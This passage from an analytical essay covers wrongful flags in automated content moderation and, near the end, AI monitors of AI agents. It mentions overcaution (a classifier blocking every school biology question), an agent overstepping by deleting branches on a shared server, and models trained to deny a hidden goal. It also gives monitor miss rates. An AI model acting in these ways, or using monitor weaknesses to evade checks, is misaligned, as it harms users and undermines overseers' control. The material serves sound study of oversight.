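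By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to the *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites. Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of 2026. The company says on average the models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 per cent more violations.

If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would make fewer of them. If reviewers made 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrongful, the models would make 87 wrongful removals and 990 correct ones. The share of removals that were correct would rise from 90 to about 92 per cent. That would be a real improvement, but most of the wrongful removals would remain.

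Meta has not disclosed how many posts it tested, in which languages, under which policies or who decided what counted as a mistake. As with Meta's overall precision, an average can hide worse results for one type of post, as in this invented example:

| Type of post | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected scams | 900 | 90 | 67 |
| Political speech | 100 | 10 | 20 |
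| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

The models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall and twice as many about political speech.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one would be little evidence of how the other performs. Meta gave the same two percentages in July and November, and in November it attributed them to its "latest tests". Either the results had not changed in four months or the company was repeating old ones.

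Outsiders may learn more from the Oversight Board, which has had confidential early access to Meta's system. In October, the Board was still asking the public how companies should test and audit such systems, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It had earlier called for independent oversight during the transition and for enough data to judge performance.

### Complaints from staff and users

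Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much less favourable account in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some teams had lost a third or half of their staff. One employee said it had become much harder to get help with a complicated case, even for people who knew someone at Meta.

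These accounts are anonymous and contain no error rates, so they can't refute the 13 per cent figure. Both could be true if the models made fewer mistakes than reviewers did and the remaining mistakes became harder to correct because Meta had laid off the people who used to correct them.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The group may have received more reports simply because more people had heard of it. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong or whether language models were responsible.

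Some wrongly banned users say they could not get a person to look at their case. Constantin (2026) retells several cases from the *New York Times* in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

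Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, lost accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so Meta's system may have reacted to something they posted. If so, the mistake was blaming the owner, and a language model that saw only the posts could easily make the same mistake. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but made no progress until the *Times* intervened.

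Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, the bans are evidence against the systems Meta is replacing and don't show that language models are worse. Appeals are a separate problem. Constantin describes the appeal process in Hanson's case as automated. Meta said in March that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts, which doesn't promise that a person will read every appeal. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

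### Tests on real posts

Majumdar and colleagues ran one of the few public tests of 2026 models on ordinary posts. They labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts under the platform's policy and found that about 27 broke the rules. They then gave several models the full policy and compared the models' decisions with those of Bluesky's existing service, which combines software with human moderators.

| System | Precision | Detection rate |
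|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's service | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude from the models' much higher F1 scores that they substantially outperform the existing service. But the models also made more wrongful flags. In the sample of 1,000 posts, the existing service missed most violations but flagged nothing wrongly, while Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 14 posts and GPT-5.6 more than 30. At the rate in this sample, Gemini would wrongly flag roughly 15 million of the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected from Bluesky between March and December 2025.

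These figures are rough because the sample contained so few violations. The perfect precision of Bluesky's service is based on only about three flags. A platform could make the models more cautious or send their flags to a person for review. Since Bluesky's service attaches labels to posts, a wrongful flag may do less damage than a removal would.

A more detailed policy helped. With only one-sentence definitions of each kind of violation, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged and improved their F1 scores by up to 25 per cent. A platform that gives its model a vague summary of the policy would therefore be responsible for many of the resulting errors. (Bluesky does not publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers had to reconstruct some of them, partly with the help of another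 language model.)

None of the four models, when given the full policy, flagged any of 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities, charities and similar bodies. That is reassuring for institutions, but institutions seldom write in dialect or use reclaimed slurs. The researchers did not test whether errors affected some groups more than others, and they showed the models each post without the surrounding conversation.

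Specialised guard models did worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to apply a fixed list of harms, flagged 15 per cent of the institutions' posts under its own rules and still flagged 4 per cent when given Bluesky's. The general-purpose model it was built from flagged 2 per cent. Training a model on one company's definition of harm seems to make it less able to apply another's.

### Do the models follow the rule they are given?

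Moderating from a written policy is attractive mainly because a platform can change the rule and get different verdicts. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* by giving four models one narrow rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording but exempted words that were mild, joking or quoted. Another covered hostile intent, and another practical instructions for causing harm.

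On one collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94 per cent of the violations of the wording rule, but only 63 per cent of its verdicts were correct. Since it missed only 6 per cent of the violations, most of its errors must have been wrongful flags, at least 31 for every 100 comments. The models often flagged joking and quoted language that the rule expressly allowed. On the other three collections, 80 to 90 per cent of GPT-5.2's verdicts under this rule were correct.

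The models also had trouble telling the rules apart. A furious wish that a politician would suffer, for example, may break a rule against hostile intent but not a rule against explaining how to hurt people. When those two rules required different verdicts, the models often gave the same verdict under both. They seemed to be judging whether the text was harmful in general, so they might keep flagging angry political speech even after a platform narrowed its policy to protect it.

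The reference answers in this test came from a formula applied to another language model's ratings. On one collection, they agreed with earlier human labels only 70 to 86 per cent of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. The Bluesky results show that newer models respond to detailed rules. But good scores on a general test of harmful content are weak evidence that a model will apply a policy's exceptions.

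### Seven systems and the same sentences

Different models can rate the same words very differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, built from templates that combined 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. The systems included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral.

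Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged a score of 0.94 from Mistral's service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. The services probably differ less in what they flag than in how they score, because they use different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's service flags sentences scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so both averages exceed the thresholds.

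The disagreement was clearer for sentences that paired a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur targeted Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. If a member of the group posted such a sentence in solidarity, a platform using Claude would probably remove it, and one using OpenAI's service would probably leave it up. Mistral's largest model often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

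When moderation systems disagree, it is sometimes unclear which one is wrong. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for such sentences as false positives, but many platforms ban praise for hateful movements. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so a written policy might have settled some of these disagreements. The models they tested also date from 2024, and in the Bluesky test, newer models with a full policy usually reached the same verdict.

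### Sharing the same mistake

Agreement between models makes moderation more predictable, but it also leaves writers whose posts are wrongly flagged with fewer other places to publish them. Suppose a writer publishes the same acceptable post on five platforms, each with a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable posts. The chance that all five flag the post is one in 10 billion if the filters' errors are independent, but one in 100 if the platforms all use the same model with the same policy. The average number of wrongful flags is the same in both cases, but a shared model concentrates them on fewer writers.

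Appeals also correct few mistakes if the same model handles them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every removal is appealed. A reviewer who would misread one in ten of the posts would restore 900, but running the same model again with the same prompt would leave nearly all of them down.

The Bluesky data give a rough idea of how much different systems' errors overlap. Majumdar and colleagues also collected 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had already labelled as violations, and judged about 163 of them acceptable. The published precision and detection rates imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about 110 of those 163, and GPT-5.6 about 120. An appeal to either model would have corrected only a quarter to a third of the original mistakes.

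Many of those posts were probably borderline. The researchers initially disagreed about 16 per cent of the sample, so some of the mistakes are debatable. People also made some of the original decisions, because Bluesky's human moderators assign three of the nine labels in the sample. Still, a model that wrongly flags one or two in a hundred randomly chosen posts wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the posts that another system had already misjudged. A different model used as a second check is therefore much more likely to repeat the first system's mistakes than its general error rate suggests.

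Models may also learn the same blind spots from their training. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions, which may include the reviewers' misreadings. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models from five developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. This evidence is only indirect, because it concerns what the models write, not what they would remove.

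The disagreements that Fasching and Lelkes found are evidence that models, at least older ones, don't all share the same blind spot. Platforms also have different policies, so the same model could remove a post from one and allow it on another. It is hard to establish how many platforms rely on the same model. Wallace cites a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work.

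An appeal to a model can do more than repeat the first decision if it adds information. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a European civil society organisation's review of more than 200 papers, lists faster appeals among the most promising uses of language models and warns against using them as "blunt removal tools". The nurse could explain that the sentence was a patient's, and the parody's author could say that the town's founder was an immigrant. A model given those explanations would be more likely to decide correctly than one that only reread the post.

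## What reduces wrongful flags, and what does it cost?

An appeal can restore a post only after the platform has taken it down. Platforms can also try to avoid wrongful removals, most easily by raising the threshold so that the filter acts only on posts it rates as almost certain to break the rules. Meta did this on a very large scale in 2025.

### Meta's change of January 2025

Kayyali recounts that on 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would now focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported the post.

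Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the other steps. Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It continued to proactively hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers.

Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly mistakes there had fallen by more than 75 per cent.

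Both figures appear to describe the number of mistakes, which depends on how many posts Meta removes and how often it is wrong. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong. If it switches off half its filters at random, it will make about 500 removals, 75 of them wrong. It has halved its wrongful removals without getting better at judging posts, and it now misses about 425 violations it used to catch.

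Meta did remove much less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. It adds that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50 per cent reduction. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the reduction comes partly from looking for fewer violations.

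A rough calculation supports SMEX. If 15 per cent of removals were wrong before the change and 10 per cent afterwards, the error rate fell by a third. For the number of mistakes to fall by three-quarters, removals would also have had to fall by more than 60 per cent. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the three-quarters fall covers only the United States, while the later error rate of about 10 per cent is global. But they suggest that removing less contributed more to the improvement than judging better did.

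### What stayed up

The downside is clearest for violent and graphic content. This table shows how many of every 10,000 content views on Facebook were of violent or graphic material that broke Meta's rules.

| Quarter | Violating views per 10,000 | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 6–7 | |
| First of 2025 | About 9 | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
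| Third of 2025 | 19–20 | Changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Last of 2025 | 15–16 | Adjustments to detection |
| Second of 2026 | 20–21 | Real-world events |

The rate roughly tripled, but Meta attributes only part of the rise to more lenient filtering. It did so most clearly for the second quarter of 2025, acknowledging that changes it made to reduce mistakes had raised prevalence. It then improved its enforcement guidance to limit the increase.

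Bullying and harassment rose only slightly at first, from 6–7 to 7–8 views per 10,000, and Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. But Meta counts only bullying that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so it would probably not count an old classmate's private joke about someone's eating disorder.

The rules on hateful conduct also changed, so comparisons over time are unreliable. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) cites leaked guidelines that allow users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. A post that the new rules permit no longer counts towards prevalence, however many people see it. Meta's statement that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent in 2025, quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), could therefore be true even if users saw more of what the old rules banned.

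The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, counted abusive Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the totals. The last two columns here adjust for the number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

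| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 80 | 140 |
| Hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 310 | 540 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 710 | 710 |

Threats quadrupled in number but rose by only about two-thirds as a share of comments. Bullying grew only as fast as the number of comments, which rose while Meta was also recommending more political content. Shares of comments are better evidence about the filters than raw counts, though a politician's staff still have to read four times as many threats. The language models CCDH used to classify the comments were about 79 per cent accurate. Errors at that rate could easily affect the totals, but they would explain the increase only if they became more common after the change.

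Sherman and colleagues surveyed 7,032 Meta users for three campaign groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD. Seventy-two per cent said harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, and 77 per cent felt less safe expressing themselves. The groups recruited respondents from their own audiences, and Sherman and colleagues say the results do not represent Meta's users in general. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* describes a more independent data series from the University of Southern California, in which bad experiences on social media mostly held steady. That series ends in January 2025, so it provides a baseline but does not show what changed afterwards.

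Meta changed its rules, filters, fact-checking and recommendations at about the same time, just as a new president took office, and there was no comparison group. The episode is good evidence that less filtering reduces wrongful removals and lets more violations through, but it can't show how much of either effect came from the higher thresholds.

### The case for a strict filter

Abuse also silences people. In 2019 Zuckerberg argued that rules against intimidation and harassment protect speech by keeping people from being frightened into silence, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, says members of Congress privately admit that fear of being targeted now affects how they vote. An ordinary user who receives threats may stop posting, and the platform's count of wrongful removals won't include the posts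 they never wrote.

Wrongful removals and missed abuse often harm the same people. A filter may remove a gay user's harmless post because it contains the word "gay", then allow a contemptuous reply that contains no slur. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused many mistakes, and noted reports from the same week that some of those mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. A higher threshold for removal would keep up more of this user's posts but expose the user to more abuse.

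Kayyali cites leaked Facebook documents showing that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time, while in Afghanistan automation took down only 0.2 per cent of hate speech. Moving a threshold could reduce either the wrongful deletions or the missed hate speech, but it couldn't give the systems the knowledge of local languages they lacked.

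The argument for strict filtering is strongest for threats and targeted harassment, which have an identifiable victim who may stop speaking. It is much weaker for a crude joke about a minister, who will probably keep speaking.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With a low threshold, the filter in the earlier example caught 4,500 of 5,000 violations and wrongly flagged 9,950 acceptable posts. Suppose a high threshold reduces this to 2,500 violations caught and 250 acceptable posts wrongly flagged.

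The low threshold stops 2,000 more violations but causes 9,700 more wrongful removals. It is worth using only if the average missed violation does at least 4.85 times as much harm as the average wrongful removal (9,700 ÷ 2,000). That could well be true of death threats but is hard to believe of mild swearing.

The same reasoning applies to a single post. If the filter's score is a reliable estimate of the probability p that the post is a violation, then removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, where R is the harm of a wrongful removal. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the harm of a missed violation. Removal is better when

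p > R ÷ (R + M)

If a missed violation and a wrongful removal are equally harmful, the platform should remove posts that are more than 50 per cent likely to be violations. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a wrongful removal, and rises to 90 per cent if the reverse is true.

Nobody can measure R and M precisely, and the platform bears little of either harm. The author loses the post and the target suffers the abuse, while the company worries about advertisers, regulators and politicians. Still, if a company had to publish its estimates, it could no longer present its threshold as purely technical. It might also have to explain why it used the same threshold for a political campaign's account in election week as for a shop's.

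### A second signal before acting

Asking for confirmation, as the artificial immune systems did, can prevent many wrongful removals for each additional violation it misses. Suppose the low-threshold filter may remove a post only if a second check agrees, and that this check also catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable posts. If the two checks err independently, the platform catches 4,050 violations instead of 4,500, and wrongful removals fall from 9,950 to about 100. Precision rises from 31 to 98 per cent.

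Nearly all of this benefit depends on the second check making its mistakes independently of the first. In the Bluesky test, language models repeated about two-thirds of the existing service's mistakes. If the second check did the same here, about 6,600 wrongful removals would remain and precision would reach only 38 per cent. The second check should therefore use different information, such as the conversation around a post or the login history of an account.

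User reports are one such signal, because the person reporting a post may know its context. But someone has to see the abuse first, and that person is often its target. According to Ynetnews, automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million in the six months after Meta's change, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Reports can also be malicious, as Cochrane suspected when Instagram restricted its account. If a platform treats each report as an independent signal, a mob can easily get a post removed.

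### Warning screens and reduced reach

A milder response makes each false positive less harmful, so a platform can justify using it on weaker evidence. Suppose that wrongly removing a post and missing a violation each do one unit of harm. Suppose also that a warning screen does a tenth of a unit of harm to an acceptable post and prevents half the harm of a violation. The platform should then leave a post alone if it is less than 17 per cent likely to be a violation, screen it if the likelihood is between 17 and 64 per cent, and remove it if the likelihood is higher.

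Meta already uses screens this way for some graphic material that people share to raise awareness. It may hide the material from under-18s and cover it for adults, who can choose whether to look. A witness's video of an air strike can stay available without being shown to adults who don't want to see bodies.

Screens suit harms that come from seeing something unexpectedly. They are of little use against a published home address or a death threat, which is just as dangerous behind a screen. They also do little to improve behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

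Mistakes are also harder to notice when a platform quietly reduces a post's reach instead of deleting it, because the user may think nobody was interested. Few users appeal these mistakes, so a platform could reduce its visible errors by demoting posts it would previously have removed, even if it judged them no more accurately.

### Better training data

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a filter that ranks posts more accurately can reduce both. Engineers can collect posts the filter misjudged, correct their labels and retrain the filter on them. The best evidence that this can work is still the experiment with identity terms by Dixon's team. A change can look like an improvement when it only makes the filter more lenient, as with ShieldGemma's new wording on reclaimed slurs.

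Newer models may achieve more, though the public evidence is incomplete. Meta reports that using language models to close gaps in enforcement reduced the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Overall precision did not noticeably fall, but Meta gave no separate figure for nudity in that announcement, so wrongful removals of pictures posted by photographers and breastfeeding mothers may still have increased.

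Retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody has found. If most successful appeals come from confident English speakers, the new training data will mainly reduce wrongful flags on their posts. Random samples of removed posts would provide a better mix, as long as the people labelling them understand the language and context.

Kayyali proposes involving users at every stage, from writing the policy to creating the datasets and configuring the system. Members of an affected community can recognise a joke or a reclaimed slur that an outsider would mark as abuse. The experiment by Sap and colleagues showed that such knowledge affects labels.

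Community labels solve only part of the problem. Activists' labels did not remove the dialect gap, and community members often disagreed about reclaimed slurs. A platform that trains on the majority's answer will overrule part of the community whenever labellers disagree. It could instead keep the disagreement in the data and send posts that divide the labellers to a reviewer. That costs more, and people who are often targets of abuse must still read a great deal of it to label it.

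### Extra review for journalists and campaigns

Mistakes about a newspaper or a candidate can affect many people, so platforms sometimes add extra review before acting against either. Meta's cross-check programme does this for selected accounts and posts. Its Dynamic-Multi Review system sends sensitive material about activism and journalism to the company's most specialised reviewers, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025).

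Selecting posts by subject is fairer than selecting accounts by fame, because an unknown witness can benefit too. But the filter must first classify the post as journalism or activism, and it fails to do this when it labels evidence of an atrocity as propaganda. A list of protected accounts avoids this problem, but harmful posts from powerful people may stay up while awaiting review, and someone who first drew attention at a protest that day won't be on the list.

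Meta can also make an exception for a post that breaks its rules but is newsworthy. This helps when the written policy itself produces a bad outcome, which more accurate enforcement would not prevent. But Meta documented only 44 such exceptions in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians, so they can do little for ordinary users.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can challenge a decision only if they know about it. In the first three months of 2024, Meta removed more than 1.1 billion pieces of Facebook content whose posters were eligible for a notice, and successfully notified them in over 81 per cent of cases, according to its *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*. Up to about 200 million removals therefore lacked a successful notice. The notification rate was higher a year later.

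A good notice also explains the rule. Meta lets users remove a first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short course on the policy. It reports that users removed more than two million strikes this way, and that nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule. The course is a sensible alternative to escalating punishment but a poor remedy for a false positive, since someone who broke no rule still has to take it to remove the strike.

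The EU's Digital Services Act sets minimum standards for all three safeguards. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the law or rule the platform relied on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam.

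Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, including when it leaves up something they reported. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Camille Hanson, whose teaching business lost its accounts, was working from Portugal. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, as the press account suggests, Meta does not seem to have met this requirement.

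Article 21 covers outside dispute bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. Users can take a dispute to one of these bodies for free or for a nominal fee, and the platform must engage with the body in good faith. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21 because reviewing complaints takes staff they may not have.

These rights help most when a delay does little damage. A photographer still benefits if a portfolio is restored after three months, but restoring a campaign page after polling day is too late to help the campaign. Abusers can also use detailed reasons to learn how to avoid the filter. Platforms can limit that risk by naming the rule and the flagged passage without disclosing the score or the exact threshold.

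Appeals also have to cover old decisions. In late 2025 Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts to make sure it was not enforcing policies that no longer exist. Such reviews help people who never appealed or whose time to appeal ran out, as happened to creators YouTube had banned under its old misinformation rules.

### What campaigners asked for in 2026

Civil-society groups disagreed about the remedy in 2026, partly because they worried about different errors. GLAAD urged platforms to restore protections for LGBTQ users and to be more open about their algorithms and moderation, The Advocate reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked supporters to sign a letter calling on Zuckerberg to reinstate the protections Meta had withdrawn. York and McSherry, of the EFF, emphasized accountability, which they argue must keep pace with automation.

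Switching the old filters back on unchanged would restore systems that Meta estimates may have been wrong in one or two of every ten removals. The case for restoring them is strongest for violent threats, where a missed violation can do serious harm and a reviewer can often confirm the threat quickly. For insults and angry political speech, Meta would first need to show that the filters had improved, with separate precision figures for each rule and language.

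## What mistakes do AI overseers make about other AI systems?

AI developers now oversee AI systems with filters much like those on social media. An AI overseer is an AI system that watches another AI system's outputs, reasoning or actions and can flag or block them. Developers use overseers because, as on social media, there is too much for people to check by hand.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on one computer. Different overseers would examine different parts of this episode.

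| Overseer | What it reads | What it could catch here |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifier | The user's request and the agent's reply | Little, since a request to tidy up is harmless |
| Action reviewer | Each command before it runs | A mass deletion that the user did not clearly request |
| Reasoning monitor | The text in which the agent works out what to do | A remark that other people might need the branches |
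| Grader | The finished work | A result that does not match the request |
| Probe | The numbers inside the model as it runs | Signs that the agent's report of its work is false |

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes monitors of outputs, reasoning, actions and internal activity as complementary. Most overseers are language models that read text. A probe, which monitors internal activity, is a much smaller classifier and takes much less computation to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, while a small language model acting as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion.

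### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions and ten are harmful. An overseer that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only nine of the 999,990 harmless actions.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A thousand false alarms in a million actions may be tolerable if software automatically prompts the agent to try another way, but if a person has to read every alarm, they may only glance at the nine real ones.

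### Harmless questions refused

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution" of written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 per cent, and that the second refuses 0.05 per cent of them, an 87 per cent drop.

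The improvement is less certain than that suggests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version's increase in refusals on real traffic was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.05 per cent is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged during a month of real traffic, so it may include some correct flags. A system of the older design in the same comparison flagged 0.073 per cent of queries, so the new system reduced flags by only about a third.

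The new system still has a very low false positive rate. A probe reads everything and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a language model for a second check. The system then combines the two scores, and fewer than 1 per cent of the escalated exchanges end in a refusal. The probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This supports adding a second check that uses different information, although Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attempts to misuse the model, not on harmless questions.

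An average false-positive rate across all users can also hide a much higher rate for a few of them. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The effect was much larger with Claude Fable 5, a later model with a broader biology filter. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unnamed tester gave the model 120 ordinary exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them: all 15 on school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

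With 15 questions per subject, the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance. But a filter that blocks every school biology question is reacting to the subject, not to danger in the request.

Anthropic's policy was largely responsible. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to develop. Blocked questions normally went to a less capable model, but the tester received an error message. In August 2026 Anthropic added detailed exceptions to the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but did not say how many it missed.

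Anthropic's figures for cybersecurity are harder to interpret. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says in one place that the newest safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. The two claims are not equivalent, because some interventions are correct. As with Meta's changes in 2025, part of the fall came from loosening the rules, since the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities.

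### An agent's actions blocked

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead unchecked. For the rest, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything the first stage flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

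| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the wrongful blocks, but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The first column comes from 10,000 actions in sessions run by Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from other people's. The second column comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

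Small error rates add up in long sessions. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could equally explain that rate.

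An outside test produced much worse figures, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary. The testers varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (20 per cent) and 27 of 142 unacceptable ones (19 per cent), so on this test a block was no evidence that an action was unacceptable. The test was small and used difficult cases, so these rates do not apply to routine work, but they suggest that the 0.4 per cent may not hold for borderline requests.

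OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands, and needs approval to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven, about 1 per cent of the actions it checked and 0.07 per cent of all actions. After these denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

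In a separate sample of actions that users had approved, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 per cent. The remaining 0.9 per cent can't be treated as a false positive rate, because users often approve dangerous actions and some of those the reviewer denied may have been dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

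Testers also grew less careful as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A system that keeps asking people about harmless actions may therefore make them worse at stopping harmful ones. The study is limited because the testers were not working on their own code and the published results do not compare how often people and auto mode blocked harmless commands.

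### Honest answers that look like lies

A lying model and an honest one can deny having a hidden goal in identical words. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They tested the probes on two specially trained models that both denied having the same goal, though only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the strongest probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

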